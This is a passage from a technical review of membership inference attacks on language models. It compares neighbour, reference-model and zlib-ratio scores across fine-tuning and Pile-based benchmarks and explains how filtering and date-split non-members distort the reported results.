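| Reference: GPT-2 before fine-tuning | 4.24% | 5.66% | 1.21% | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Reference: other news categories / mental-health tweets | 4.91% | 6.49% | – | 0.78 | 0.81 | – |
| Reference: other news dataset / offensive tweets | 4.76% | 6.61% | – | 0.75 | 0.77 | – |
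| Neighbours | 8.29% | 7.35% | 2.32% | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Reference: ideal | 18.90% | 13.90% | 11.70% | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

The neighbour score clearly beat plain loss on all three collections. On news, its AUC was 0.79, compared with 0.64 for plain loss. Under the formula AUC = Φ(τ / (σ√2)), an AUC of 0.64 corresponds to a training effect about half as large as the spread of the scores, and 0.79 to an effect slightly larger than the spread. Subtracting the neighbours' loss therefore roughly doubled the signal-to-noise ratio, and the ideal reference doubled it again.

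The neighbour score beat the realistic reference models on every dataset at an FPR of 1%, and on news it detected almost twice as many members as the untuned GPT-2 reference. By AUC, it led the best realistic reference by only 0.01 on news, and on tweets it scored 0.77, below the 0.81 of the reference trained on mental-health posts. Mattern and colleagues also gave those reference models an advantage that no real attacker would have, by training each for several epochs and keeping the version that gave the best attack.

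The paper also describes the neighbour score as competitive with the ideal reference. That holds only at the strictest cut-off, a false-positive rate of 0.01%, where the neighbour score caught 0.29% of the news members and the ideal reference caught 0.16%. With 60,000 non-members, this cut-off allows six false alarms, so a few unusual texts determine where it falls. At a rate of 1%, the ideal reference caught more than twice as many members as the neighbour score on news and five times as many on Wikipedia.

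On Wikipedia text, correcting for difficulty made a large difference. Plain loss had an AUC of 0.52, barely better than guessing, but the ideal reference reached 0.90, so fine-tuning had made the training text clearly detectable. The neighbour score fell between the two. Mattern and colleagues did not include the zlib ratio, so their results cannot be used to rank all three corrections.

### How close a reference model must be

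Mattern and colleagues also trained reference models on the ideal data but stopped training at different points. The reference-model attack worked best when the reference model's perplexity was about the same as the target's. It outperformed the neighbour attack only when the two perplexities were very close.

The reference-model attack must suffer because fine-tuning helps with some texts more than others. A uniformly higher reference loss would do no harm, since subtracting a constant from every score leaves the ranking unchanged. But a reference model that has never learned the conventions of news summaries will have a much higher loss than the target model on a summary full of them, and the difference will look like a sign of membership. Neighbours avoid this problem because they contain the same conventions and the target model itself scores them.

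### More neighbours, more changed words

The attack detected more training text when it used more neighbours. On news, the TPR at 1% FPR was 2.98% with 5 neighbours, 4.57% with 10, 6.65% with 25, 8.19% with 50 and 8.29% with 100. With 5 neighbours, the attack did worse than plain loss, which had a TPR of 3.50%. Five neighbours replace at most five words of the text, so one odd substitute can shift the average. On tweets, the rate still rose from 6.63% with 50 neighbours to 7.35% with 100.

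Changing more words per neighbour made the results worse. With two changed words instead of one, the TPR fell from 8.29% to 4.09% on news, from 7.35% to 4.86% on tweets and from 2.32% to 1.76% on Wikipedia. Three words gave similar or slightly lower rates. This is probably because a text with several substitutes is less plausible and so a worse guide to the original's difficulty.

The way the method picks combinations may also explain the result. It adds up the scores of the individual swaps and keeps the 100 combinations with the highest totals. Fifteen good swaps at different positions make 105 pairs, so the 100 two-word neighbours may use very few different substitutes. Their results are close to those for ten one-word neighbours (4.57% on news, 4.88% on tweets and 1.81% on Wikipedia). A test with randomly chosen combinations would distinguish between the two explanations.

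### Differentially private training

Mattern and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 on the news summaries with differential privacy, which limits each example's influence on training and adds random noise. Lower values of the privacy parameter ε give stronger protection. The neighbour score's TPR at 1% FPR fell from 8.29% to 1.52% with ε = 10 and to 1.29% with ε = 5, close to the 1% that guessing would give.

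The training protected the texts from this attack far better than was mathematically guaranteed. Galli and colleagues explain that the guarantee limits the ratio of TPR to FPR to e^ε. For ε = 5 that limit is 148, which would still allow a test to catch every member at an FPR of 1%.

The experiment also checks whether the benchmark's members and non-members are different kinds of text. If they were, the score would probably have separated them under private training too. Instead, it nearly stopped separating them, which suggests that most of the 8.29% came from the effect of training on individual texts.

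### Are neighbours equally likely?

The method assumes that the original and its neighbours would have about the same loss if the model had not been trained on the original. This is doubtful because writers choose words that suit the rest of the text. If a news story is set in Lyon and later mentions the Rhône, changing "Lyon" to "Paris" makes "Rhône" less predictable, whether or not the story was in the training data.

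An opposite effect can offset this one. A writer's word is often less predictable than BERT's substitute, and replacing it then lowers the loss. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) describes the gap as close to zero on average for human-written passages and positive for text that the model wrote.

The main problem is that the gap varies between texts. If it were constant, adjusting the cut-off would correct for it. A non-member full of official titles and fixed expressions, where almost any substitute is wrong, might have a loss of 1.60 and neighbours at 1.80, for a score of −0.20. It would look more like a member than the court report in the earlier example. A member whose words all have good synonyms could have a score near zero.

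Duan and colleagues provide indirect evidence that edits raise the loss. They took Wikipedia articles and scientific papers from the pretraining data of Pythia, a family of open models, and cut them to at most 200 words. They then replaced 5% of the tokens with BERT's suggestions and measured the loss on the altered copies. A loss cut-off that misclassified 10% of real non-members as training data classified only 2.3% of the altered Wikipedia texts and 2.5% of the altered papers as training data.

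If the copies had been as easy to predict as real non-members, about 10% would have passed, and more if training on the originals had also made the copies easier to predict. The edits must therefore have raised the loss by more than training lowered it. With scores based on a reference model, 8.2% of the altered Wikipedia texts and 4.0% of the altered papers passed at the same kind of cut-off. These rates are closer to 10%, presumably because an awkward substitute also raises the reference model's loss.

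The experiment is not a direct test of the neighbour score. Duan and colleagues applied only loss and reference scores to the altered copies, and they changed about ten words in a 200-word text, whereas Mattern and colleagues changed one. Duan and colleagues also did not alter the non-members in the same way, which would have shown how much the edits change the scores of text the model was not trained on.

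A second version of the experiment replaced tokens with random ones from the model's vocabulary. A single random token stopped every altered copy from passing the loss test, even at the 10% cut-off. This effect is surprisingly strong, because a very unlikely token might add 15 nats to the total loss. In a 250-token text, that is only 0.06 nats per token, which should leave many easy texts below the cut-off. The results for BERT's substitutes are easier to reconcile with how an average loss behaves.

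### When neighbours are too close

Neighbours can also fail because they resemble the original too much. Training on a text lowers the loss on its near-copies as well. If a fraction κ of the training effect carries over to the neighbours, the score becomes

score(x) = [D(x) − D̄(x)] − m·(1 − κ)·τ(x),

leaving out noise. D̄(x) is the average loss the neighbours would have if the original had not been in the training data. If κ is 0.9, subtraction removes nine-tenths of the signal.

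κ is likely to be large for one-word swaps in a left-to-right model. The tokens before the changed word cancel exactly, including any effect of training on them. If the swaps are spread evenly over the text, half the tokens come before the change on average, so about half of an evenly spread training effect cancels. The tokens after the change may also keep much of their training effect in the neighbour.

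Rita, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) examined this trade-off on image classifiers in *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors*. They made neighbours with Stable Diffusion, an image generator. In one example, mild variations of a training image received scores like those of a member, while the scores of stronger variations came closer to those the original image received from models that had not been trained on it. Variations that are too strong no longer represent the original. The best distance varied from image to image, and they found no single setting that worked for all images.

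They improved the results by scoring the neighbours on an early version of the target model, saved before it had memorised much, and the original text on the final version. Only someone with access to the saved versions, such as the developer, can do this. For a fine-tuned language model, the pretrained model could serve as the early version.

### Cost and a cheaper variant

The neighbour score takes much more computation than the other scores. With 100 neighbours, the target model has to process 101 versions of each text. Plain loss and the zlib ratio need only one pass through the target, and a reference-model score needs one through the target and one through the reference. Scoring all 120,000 news summaries in Mattern and colleagues' experiment would take about 12 million passes through GPT-2. To generate the neighbours, BERT also has to process each text once for every position, because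 the dropout applies to a different word each time.

Galli and colleagues' noisy-neighbour method does not need BERT. It creates neighbours by adding noise to the embeddings inside the target model, and it uses only ten per text. Since the noise has the same strength for every text of a given length, all of those neighbours lie at about the same distance from their originals, which is hard to ensure with synonyms. However, the tester needs access to the model's embedding layer, which an outsider with only a programming interface does not have. Galli and colleagues therefore recommend the method to auditors who work with the model's owner.

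The noisy-neighbour attack had an AUC of 0.727 on a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on 60% of a collection of Wikipedia articles, with the rest as non-members. Comparison with ten reference models, each trained on a tenth of the fine-tuning data, had an AUC of 0.753. The noisy-neighbour attack came close to this without any extra training, but its AUC depends heavily on the strength of the noise. The AUC peaked sharply at one noise strength, and finding that strength requires texts whose membership is already known.

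Galli and colleagues did not compare noise with the original word-swap method, partly because they had trouble reproducing some of Mattern and colleagues' results. They suspected that the technique for generating synonyms caused the trouble.

To detect machine-written text, *Fast-DetectGPT* uses the model's probabilities for each token given the preceding text, which avoids the repeated passes needed to score many complete rewrites.

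### Later tests on fine-tuned models

The advantage over plain loss did not appear in a later test with larger models. Lu, Chi and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned three models with about three billion parameters each for two epochs on medical dialogues, medical instructions and news summaries. Members and non-members came from the same datasets. A blind classifier that used only which words occur in a text had AUCs between 0.485 and 0.536, so there was little distribution shift between the two groups.

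The neighbour score had a lower AUC than plain loss in all nine combinations of model and dataset. Its AUCs ranged from 0.527 to 0.669, compared with 0.701 to 0.929 for plain loss. At an FPR of 1%, the neighbour score identified 0.6% to 3.2% of the members. The table gives the AUCs for one of the models, Llama 3.2 3B.

| Test | Medical dialogues | Medical instructions | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
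| Loss | 0.708 | 0.904 | 0.885 |
| zlib ratio | 0.703 | 0.917 | 0.888 |
| Neighbours | 0.614 | 0.535 | 0.621 |
| Reference: base model | 0.736 | 0.878 | 0.871 |
| SPV-MIA | 0.725 | 0.932 | 0.959 |
| Altered copies as context | 0.763 | 0.977 | 0.927 |

One likely reason is that plain loss was already a strong test here. In Mattern and colleagues' experiments, plain loss gave AUCs between 0.52 and 0.64. Differences in difficulty between texts hid most of the signal, so correcting for them helped. When the effect of training on loss is large compared with those differences, the correction helps less, and it removes more of the signal if training also lowers the neighbours' loss. A poor choice of substitute words could also have contributed.

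The altered copies were still useful as context for the original text, and used this way they outperformed plain loss in eight of the nine combinations. Lu and colleagues' own method places an altered copy before the text and measures how much this lowers the loss on the text. The loss tends to fall further for a non-member, because the model has more left to learn about it. In a separate check, they briefly continued training on a mixture of members and non-members, and the loss fell by an average of 0.368 on the non-members and 0.125 on the members.

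SPV-MIA beat plain loss in all nine combinations. It computes a neighbour gap under both the target model and a reference model trained on text that the target generated, and compares the two gaps. This should cancel the part of the gap that comes from the writer's choice of words, since an ill-fitting substitute raises the loss under both models. However, most of the improvement may come from the reference model. A simpler attack in the same experiment, which compared losses with those of a separately trained reference model and used no neighbours, did better than SPV-MIA in four of the nine combinations.

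Other recent attacks on fine-tuned models use no neighbours and focus on where in a text the target and reference models differ. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares a fine-tuned Pythia model with its pretrained version, token by token. On synthetic school lessons, fine-tuning lowered the loss by an average of 0.393 nats per token on members and 0.331 on non-members. In both groups, the largest drops occurred on vocabulary typical of the subject, so they did not help distinguish members from non-members and added a lot of noise to the average.

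Their attack therefore moves a short window along the text and counts how often the target's loss within the window is lower than the reference's, instead of averaging the difference over the whole text. Suppose a 20-token non-member contains one technical term whose loss fell by 4 nats, while the loss on each of the other tokens rose by 0.05. The average drop is 0.15 nats. A member of the same length whose loss fell by 0.10 on every token would look less like a member by this average. With three-token windows, the target has the lower loss in all 18 of the member's windows but in at most three of the non-member's.

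Averaged over eleven datasets, the window attack had an AUC of 0.839, compared with 0.754 for the best earlier method, and caught 14.6% of members at an FPR of 1%, compared with 5.2%. On the school lessons, the AUC was 0.834 with windows of four tokens but only 0.702 with windows of 32 tokens, about the same as comparing whole-text averages. Chen and colleagues did not test the plain neighbour score, but it also averages over the whole text, so the same kind of noise might affect it.

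*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) uses only the tokens where the fine-tuned model's top prediction is wrong. For members, the correct token still tends to have a higher probability there than under the pretrained model. The attack takes one pass through each of the two models, about a fiftieth of the compute needed to score a text with 100 neighbours.

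*JUMP* (Jun and No, 2026) measured how much such an attack depends on the pretrained model. The study used diffusion language models, which can fill in many hidden words at once, and hid the words that were hardest for the pretrained model to predict. The attack compared how well the fine-tuned and pretrained models restored those words, and reached average AUCs of 0.902 and 0.942 on two fine-tuned models. A version that used only the fine-tuned model reached 0.609 and 0.638.

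## Five attacks compared on the Pile

Pretraining data is harder to detect than fine-tuning data. In 2024, Duan and colleagues compared all three corrections with plain loss on pretraining data, and later tests build on their results. They also tested a fifth score, Min-K%, the average negative log-probability of the k% of tokens to which the model gives the lowest probability (here 20%). On their main set of models, no score reached an AUC of 0.6 on any kind of text except source code.

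### Models, texts and settings

The targets were Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, which the research group EleutherAI trained on a public collection called the Pile. According to *MoPe* (2023), which tested a different attack on the same models, the Pile holds 825 gigabytes of text from 22 mostly academic sources, or about 300 billion tokens. Removing near-duplicate documents leaves 207 billion tokens. Duan and colleagues mainly tested the models trained on this smaller version, as they stood after 99,000 training steps, almost exactly one pass through the data.

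The Pile suits a membership test because its creators shuffled the documents and set some aside before anyone trained on the rest. Members and non-members therefore come from the same distribution, as the membership game requires. Duan and colleagues took 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members from each of seven domains, and 10,000 of each from the Pile as a whole. They used only documents of more than 100 words and kept at most the first 200 words of each. The 200-word cap reduces the zlib ratio's bias towards long texts but does not remove it, since some documents are shorter than the cap.

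Some documents in the test set repeat passages from the training set, so the researchers dropped a non-member if more than 80% of its 13-word sequences also occurred in the training data. A 200-word text has 188 such sequences, so it could have up to 150 matches and still be kept. This rule lets in some near-copies. If someone copies a training document and changes every twentieth word, only 35% of the 13-word sequences still match, and the copy is kept as a non-member. The rule also removes new texts made up mostly of standard passages.

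For the neighbour attack, BERT replaced 5% of each text. Mattern and colleagues had changed only one word and got worse results when they changed two, so the low neighbour scores on the Pile may be partly due to the 5% setting.

The reference model was StableLM-Base-Alpha-3B-v2, an open model with three billion parameters. Duan and colleagues tried eight reference models and chose the one that did best. Because they chose it on the same benchmark, the reference-model attack's results are probably slightly too good.

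Duan, Suri and colleagues published their texts and ready-made neighbours as a benchmark, *MIMIR*. Its several versions differ in how strictly the non-members were filtered.

### Results on the largest model

The table gives the AUCs for the 12-billion-parameter model. Pile CC consists of general web pages, PubMed Central of biomedical papers, HackerNews of online discussions and DM Mathematics of mathematical problems.

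| Domain | Loss | zlib ratio | Neighbours | Reference model | Min-K% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.516 | 0.524 | 0.520 | 0.579 | 0.517 |
| Pile CC | 0.516 | 0.517 | 0.514 | 0.582 | 0.521 |
| PubMed Central | 0.506 | 0.506 | 0.497 | 0.559 | 0.512 |
| ArXiv | 0.527 | 0.521 | 0.519 | 0.555 | 0.530 |
| HackerNews | 0.518 | 0.512 | 0.515 | 0.565 | 0.533 |
| DM Mathematics | 0.485 | 0.481 | 0.475 | 0.512 | 0.495 |
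| GitHub | 0.678 | 0.690 | 0.660 | 0.559 | 0.683 |
| Whole Pile | 0.513 | 0.515 | 0.511 | 0.558 | 0.521 |

Dividing the loss by compressed size made almost no difference. The zlib ratio beat plain loss by 0.012 on GitHub, 0.008 on Wikipedia and 0.001 on Pile CC, tied with it on PubMed Central, and did worse on the other three domains. The average gain over the seven domains was less than 0.001. The neighbour attack beat plain loss only on Wikipedia, by 0.004.

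Most of these gaps are too small to interpret. When an AUC is close to 0.5, its standard error with m members and n non-members is about

√((m + n + 1) / (12mn)),

which comes to 0.013 for 1,000 of each. Wang and colleagues obtained the same figure by resampling in a test of that size. On Wikipedia, the AUC of plain loss is therefore only 1.2 standard errors above guessing.

A difference between two scores is somewhat more precise than this suggests, because both scores use the same texts. If a sample contains non-members that are unusually easy to predict, both AUCs fall. If the two errors have correlation r, the standard error of the difference is 0.013 · √(2(1 − r)), which is 0.018 if r is 0 and 0.006 if r is 0.9. Even with the smaller standard error, the zlib ratio's lead on Wikipedia is only about 1.4 standard errors.

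The reference model's lead is much clearer. Outside GitHub, it beat plain loss by between 0.027 and 0.066, and on Wikipedia and Pile CC the gap would exceed three standard errors even if the errors were independent. But it was of little use to anyone who needs to avoid false accusations. At an FPR of 1%, the reference score identified 0.6% of Wikipedia members, below the 1% expected from guessing, and 1.7% of Pile CC members. The zlib ratio identified 0.7% and 1.5%, respectively.

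In *SoK*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) reran the attacks on the benchmark without GitHub, using the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. The zlib ratio was within 0.002 of plain loss in all six domains. The neighbour attack did better than plain loss on ArXiv and DM Mathematics and worse on Wikipedia, the reverse of the results for the larger model. Such reversals would be expected if most of the differences between these two attacks were noise.

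Duan and colleagues also tested OLMo, the predecessor of OLMo 2, and some AUCs were clearly below 0.5, the level of random guessing. On text from Reddit, plain loss had an AUC of 0.464 for the one-billion-parameter model and 0.463 for the seven-billion-parameter model. With 1,000 texts in each group, that is almost three standard errors below 0.5. Training should lower the loss on members, so it cannot easily explain why their loss was higher than that of non-members. The members were probably somewhat harder texts. A difference of the same size in the other direction would have looked like a successful attack.

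### The effect of a single pass

A 200-word text has roughly 270 tokens, and each step of Pythia's training processes about 2.1 million, so the text makes up about one part in 7,800 of a single step. The whole pass takes 99,000 steps, and any trace the text leaves must persist through the later updates to be detectable.

Duan and colleagues used versions of the models saved during training to test how the amount of training data affects the attacks. For each version, they took members from the most recent 100 steps so that forgetting would not distort the comparison. The AUC started near 0.5, rose sharply over the first few thousand steps and then declined slowly. They suggest that a model overfits more while it has been trained on little data for its size, and generalises better later.

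They also found some forgetting. By the end of the pass, members from the latest steps were slightly easier to detect than older ones. Banaei and colleagues measured this more directly in their insertion experiment with OLMo 2. Documents inserted during the first 4,000 of nearly 24,000 updates kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end.

Repetition had the opposite effect. Duan and colleagues tested existing models with 2.8 billion parameters, all trained on 55 billion tokens of web text. Some were trained on 55 billion different tokens once, others on a smaller set repeated up to 14 times. The AUC rose roughly linearly with the number of epochs. The design cannot fully separate the effect of repetition from that of dataset size, because 14 passes leave room for only about four billion different tokens. But more repetition and a smaller dataset should both raise the AUC, and both are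 typical of fine-tuning.

A rough calculation shows how much repeated training on a text could raise the AUC. Under the formula AUC = Φ(τ / (σ√2)), an AUC of 0.516 corresponds to a training effect τ of about 6% of the spread in losses σ. If ten passes over the text made the effect ten times larger and left the spread unchanged, the AUC would be 0.66.

More passes over the training data do not always make the attacks more successful. In a second experiment, Duan and colleagues followed a SILO model with about 1.3 billion parameters as it repeated its training data. On HackerNews, the AUC rose at first and then levelled off or fell, while on DM Mathematics it fell with further passes. The two sources made up only 5.9% and 3.5% of the training data, and the researchers suspect that the model increasingly fitted the larger sources. The mathematical problems also consist largely of digits and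 symbols in similar patterns, so there may be little to memorise about any one of them.

The attacks worked slightly better on larger models. Between 70 million and 12 billion parameters, the AUC on Wikipedia rose from 0.503 to 0.516 for plain loss and from 0.504 to 0.579 for the reference score. Both were higher, at 0.535 and 0.639, for the 12-billion-parameter model trained on the Pile without deduplication, presumably because it had been trained on some articles several times. The zlib ratio reached 0.544 on that model, still less than 0.01 above plain loss.

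### How far the corrections could have helped

Training can leave a usable trace even when plain loss has a low AUC. On the GPT-2 model that Mattern and colleagues fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, plain loss was about as weak as on the Pile, but an ideal reference model revealed a strong signal.

On the Pile, even with the best reference model the researchers found, the scores of training texts and unseen texts mostly overlapped. The sample from the whole Pile gives the most precise figures, with 10,000 texts per group and a standard error of 0.004. By the same formula, plain loss's AUC of 0.513 corresponds to a training effect of about 5% of the spread, and the reference score's 0.558 to about 21%. The reference model improved the ratio of signal to noise more than fourfold, but this was still far too little to identify individual texts.

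Part of the problem is the reference model, which ideally would have trained on similar text but not on the members. But developers of large models all collect much of the same public web, and StableLM's training data included parts of the Pile. Duan and colleagues think StableLM worked comparatively well because it had trained on far more text than Pythia, so any one document affected it less. Banaei and colleagues used a near-perfect reference to show that a more accurate estimate of difficulty can distinguish members from non-members much better, although even that attack caught few members at an FPR of 1%.

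Nik Khah found a similarly faint trace with a method that largely cancels out sentence difficulty. The study scored 747 sentences from six novels with both OLMo 2 and Pythia, whose training corpora contain different numbers of copies of each sentence. If copies lower the loss, the model whose corpus has relatively more copies of a sentence should have a relatively lower loss on it. Among sentences from the same book, the rank correlation between relative copy number and relative loss was −0.08 for the pair of models with about seven billion parameters, where −1 is a perfect relationship. The correlation had the expected sign, but copy number accounted for less than 1% of the variation in the loss difference.

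The same study helps to explain why neighbours did poorly. Nik Khah replaced one word in each of 92 sentences with a near-synonym. The original had the lower loss in more than 90% of the pairs, by about 0.4 nats per token. This gap is large because the sentences had only 10 to 16 words. But it was about the same whether a sentence appeared once in the training data or a hundred times. It seems to reflect how well the original word fitted the sentence, which an attacker using a neighbour score would mistake for evidence of training.

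The zlib ratio probably failed because most texts within a single domain have the same length and a similar style. Their compressed sizes therefore differ less than those of GPT-2's samples did, so dividing by compressed size changes the ranking little.

### Overlap between members and non-members

Duan and colleagues' other main explanation is that many non-members are not entirely new to the model. They measured this by n-gram overlap, the share of a text's n-word sequences that occur somewhere in the training data. For a text of w words,

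overlap = (number of its n-word sequences found in the training data) / (w − n + 1).

Measured in seven-word sequences, the average overlap between non-members and the training data was 32.5% on Wikipedia, 39.3% on ArXiv and 41.0% on PubMed Central. It was 72.8% on DM Mathematics and 76.9% on GitHub. This overlap includes quotations, standard phrases and fixed formats. If the model has learned these passages from other documents, its loss is also low on non-members that contain them. Training on a member that contains them also lowers its loss by less, because the model would have predicted them well anyway.

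To test the explanation, the researchers replaced the non-members with others whose seven-word overlap was at most 20%, keeping the same members and model. The AUCs rose sharply. On PubMed Central, plain loss's AUC rose from 0.506 to 0.780.

This result is hard to interpret because selecting for low overlap also selects unusual texts. A biomedical paper that shares almost no seven-word sequences with a huge collection of other papers is probably atypical, and a language model would predict it poorly even if overlap had no bearing on membership. Duan and colleagues warn that the filtered test departs from the membership game, and they do not recommend it as a benchmark.

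Meeus and colleagues measured the problem with a blind classifier that counts words. They trained it on 80% of the texts in each domain and tested it on the rest. The next table compares its AUC with those of the attacks on the 12-billion-parameter model. In each cell, the first number is for the lenient filter used in the main results, and the second is for the strict one.

| Domain | Blind classifier | Loss | zlib ratio | Neighbours | Reference model |
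|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.516 → 0.580 | 0.516 → 0.666 | 0.524 → 0.631 | 0.520 → 0.612 | 0.579 → 0.677 |
| Pile CC | 0.525 → 0.539 | 0.516 → 0.574 | 0.517 → 0.560 | 0.514 → 0.566 | 0.582 → 0.644 |
| PubMed Central | 0.508 → 0.783 | 0.506 → 0.780 | 0.506 → 0.772 | 0.497 → 0.737 | 0.559 → 0.595 |
| ArXiv | 0.501 → 0.730 | 0.527 → 0.787 | 0.521 → 0.780 | 0.519 → 0.773 | 0.555 → 0.715 |
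| GitHub | 0.679 → 0.860 | 0.678 → 0.878 | 0.690 → 0.908 | 0.660 → 0.877 | 0.559 → 0.615 |

Under the strict filter, a blind classifier that only counts words separated the PubMed Central groups as well as plain loss did, so the rise in AUC from 0.506 to 0.780 is not evidence that the model remembers its members. The classifier did less well on Wikipedia, but it ignores word order, so its AUC is only a lower limit on how different the two groups are.

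The reference score corrected well for difficulty on PubMed Central and GitHub. It rose only from 0.559 to 0.595 on PubMed Central and from 0.559 to 0.615 on GitHub, presumably because the unusual texts were hard for the reference model too. The correction was much weaker on ArXiv, where the score rose to 0.715.

Neither the zlib ratio nor neighbour comparison offered much protection. On PubMed Central and ArXiv, results for the zlib ratio rose almost exactly as much as those for plain loss, so compressed size did not reflect what made the new non-members harder to predict. Neighbour comparison was probably affected by standard phrases, where almost any substitution raises the loss. The filter removed non-members with many such phrases but did not remove members, and this alone would give the members larger neighbour gaps.

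A fairer test of the overlap explanation would apply the same limit to both groups before deciding which texts become members. Banaei and colleagues came close to this. They searched the training data for copies of each candidate document that was meant to be new, replaced any document with a verbatim match of 40 words or more, and then used coin flips to decide which documents became members. The plain loss attack still did little better than guessing. Shorter matches remained, so overlap may still play a role, but removing long copies was clearly not enough to make members detectable.

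The blind classifier found little evidence of a shift in most of the main results. Under the lenient filter, its AUC was between 0.497 and 0.525 in every domain except GitHub, but those estimates vary by 0.02 to 0.04 between runs. The check can therefore rule out a large shift, but not a small one that could produce the 0.516 that plain loss scored on Wikipedia.

### Why GitHub looked different

GitHub was the only domain where the attacks seemed to work. The zlib ratio had an AUC of 0.690 and caught 17.4% of members at an FPR of 1%, compared with 13.9% for plain loss and 0.8% for the reference score. At face value, these figures suggest that models memorise code far more than prose, and that the zlib ratio detects this memorisation best.

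The filter is a more likely explanation. Code is so repetitive that even the lenient filter removed most of the typical non-members, and many of those left were unusual. One was a news article in Burmese, stored in a repository of language resources. Meeus and colleagues' blind classifier, which doesn't use the model, scored 0.507 on GitHub files taken directly from the Pile's training and test sets, and 0.679 after the lenient filter. Plain loss scored 0.678 on the filtered files, no better than the blind classifier.

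Licences probably account for much of the difference. Many code files open with a standard licence, and the benchmark keeps only the first 200 words of each file. A non-member that opens with a long licence shares most of its 13-word sequences with the training data, so the filter removes it. A member with the same licence stays in the sample. If 40% of all files opened this way and the rest showed no difference between the groups, labelling every file with a licence as a member would give an AUC of 0.70, even if training had no effect on the model.

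This would also explain the order of the scores. The zlib ratio would do best because it is very low for familiar licences, whereas subtracting the reference model's loss makes these files look ordinary.

The smallest Pythia model provides further evidence, because with 70 million parameters it should memorise very little from one pass. On this model, the loss test scored 0.503 on Wikipedia but 0.629 on GitHub, where it caught 13.1% of members at an FPR of 1%. On a model about 170 times larger, that share rose only to 13.9%. If the test were detecting memorised files, the share should have grown much more with model size.

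Code may also have affected the sample from the whole Pile. On the 6.9-billion-parameter model, plain loss identified 2.6% of the members in that sample at an FPR of 1%, but at most 1.0% in any of the six domains other than GitHub. Some of the small advantage over guessing on the whole Pile may therefore come from the filter.

The filtered GitHub files cannot be used to determine whether code is safe from membership inference. Wang and colleagues argue that the remedy is to remove duplicates from the whole corpus before splitting it at random, so that the same rule applies to members and non-members. This is impossible for a model that has already been trained.

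Meeus and colleagues recommend the lenient version of the benchmark without GitHub, but later work has not always followed this advice. *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA* (2025) describes the benchmark as free of large distribution shifts because its creators shuffled the documents before splitting them, but this overlooks the effect of the filter. *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (2026) reports AUCs for the zlib ratio of 0.879 to 0.912 on GitHub and about 0.77 on PubMed Central. These are close to the 0.908 and 0.772 that Duan and colleagues obtained with the strict filter, which suggests the paper used the strict version. A new attack with an AUC of 0.8 on those PubMed Central texts would score only slightly higher than a word count.

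## Benchmarks split by date and benchmarks split at random

On the Pile, no score reached an AUC of 0.6 outside the GitHub subset, but other papers report 0.7 or more for the same scores on similar models. Most of the difference comes from the choice of non-members. Few developers publish a random held-out set like the Pile's, and many keep their training data secret, so researchers testing these developers' models have to find non-members elsewhere. Text written after the developers collected their data seems to be the safest choice, because it cannot be in the training set.

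### Old and new Wikipedia articles

*Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (Shi, Ajith and colleagues, 2024) introduced WikiMIA, the best-known benchmark of this kind. The members are 394 Wikipedia articles about events, all from before 2017, which count as members because most large models released since then trained on Wikipedia. The non-members are 394 event articles created after 1 January 2023. The researchers cut the articles to lengths between 32 and 256 words and had ChatGPT paraphrase them to make a second version.

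The table gives the AUCs for five models on the original articles, then the averages over those models for both versions. The reference model here is a smaller model, usually from the same family, such as LLaMA 7B for LLaMA 65B.

| Test | Pythia 2.8B | GPT-NeoX 20B | LLaMA 30B | LLaMA 65B | OPT 66B | Average, original | Average, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
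| zlib ratio | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Neighbours | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Smaller reference model | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.64 |

With 394 texts in each group, the standard error of an AUC is about 0.02. The four scores' results on the original articles are therefore too close to rank, but all four scores do far better than guessing.

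Shi and colleagues included paraphrases of the articles to find out whether a test can recognise a training text in other words. Plain loss did almost as well on the paraphrases as on the originals. If the low loss on members came from memory of their exact wording, paraphrasing should have weakened the test. A simpler possible explanation is that the model was trained on more text about the members' topics. A model trained in 2022 may have processed thousands of pages about the 2014 World Cup and none about an earthquake in 2023. It would predict a newly written article about the World Cup better than one about the earthquake, even though neither was in its training data.

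### One model with two sets of non-members

Duan and colleagues tested the effect of dates by keeping the model and the source of the members fixed and changing the non-members. The members were Wikipedia articles from the Pile, collected before March 2020. For the date-shifted test, the non-members were Wikipedia articles created between August 2023 and January 2024. The researchers put the title at the top of each new article, as in the Pile, and cut each article in both groups to at most 200 words. The table compares the results with those for non-members from the same period as the members.

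| Test | Same period, Pythia 12B | Date-shifted, Pythia 12B | Date-shifted, Pythia 160M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.516 | 0.680 | 0.643 |
| zlib ratio | 0.524 | 0.607 | 0.541 |
| Neighbours | 0.520 | 0.626 | 0.600 |
| Reference model | 0.579 | 0.796 | 0.602 |
| Min-K% | 0.517 | 0.719 | 0.648 |

Under the formula AUC = Φ(τ / (σ√2)), an AUC of 0.680 corresponds to a gap between the groups' average losses of about 66% of the spread, and 0.516 to a gap of 6%. If training contributed the same 6% in both tests, it accounts for less than a tenth of the gap in the date-shifted one. Results for the smallest model in the table, Pythia 160M, support this. On articles from the same period, plain loss had an AUC of 0.504, so the test detected almost no memorisation. With the newer non-members, the AUC was 0.643, not far below that for a model 75 times larger.

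The new articles also shared less text with the training data. On average, 13.9% of their seven-word sequences occurred in the Pile, compared with 32.5% for the non-members from the same period.

### How calibration changes a score that comes from dates

The zlib ratio and neighbour comparison scored lower than plain loss on the date-shifted articles, probably because calibration also removes part of the difference in difficulty between the groups. Suppose the new articles are harder for the target model by an average of δ nats per token, and the difficulty estimate rises by a fraction α of that amount. After subtraction, the gap between the groups is

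τ + (1 − α)·δ,

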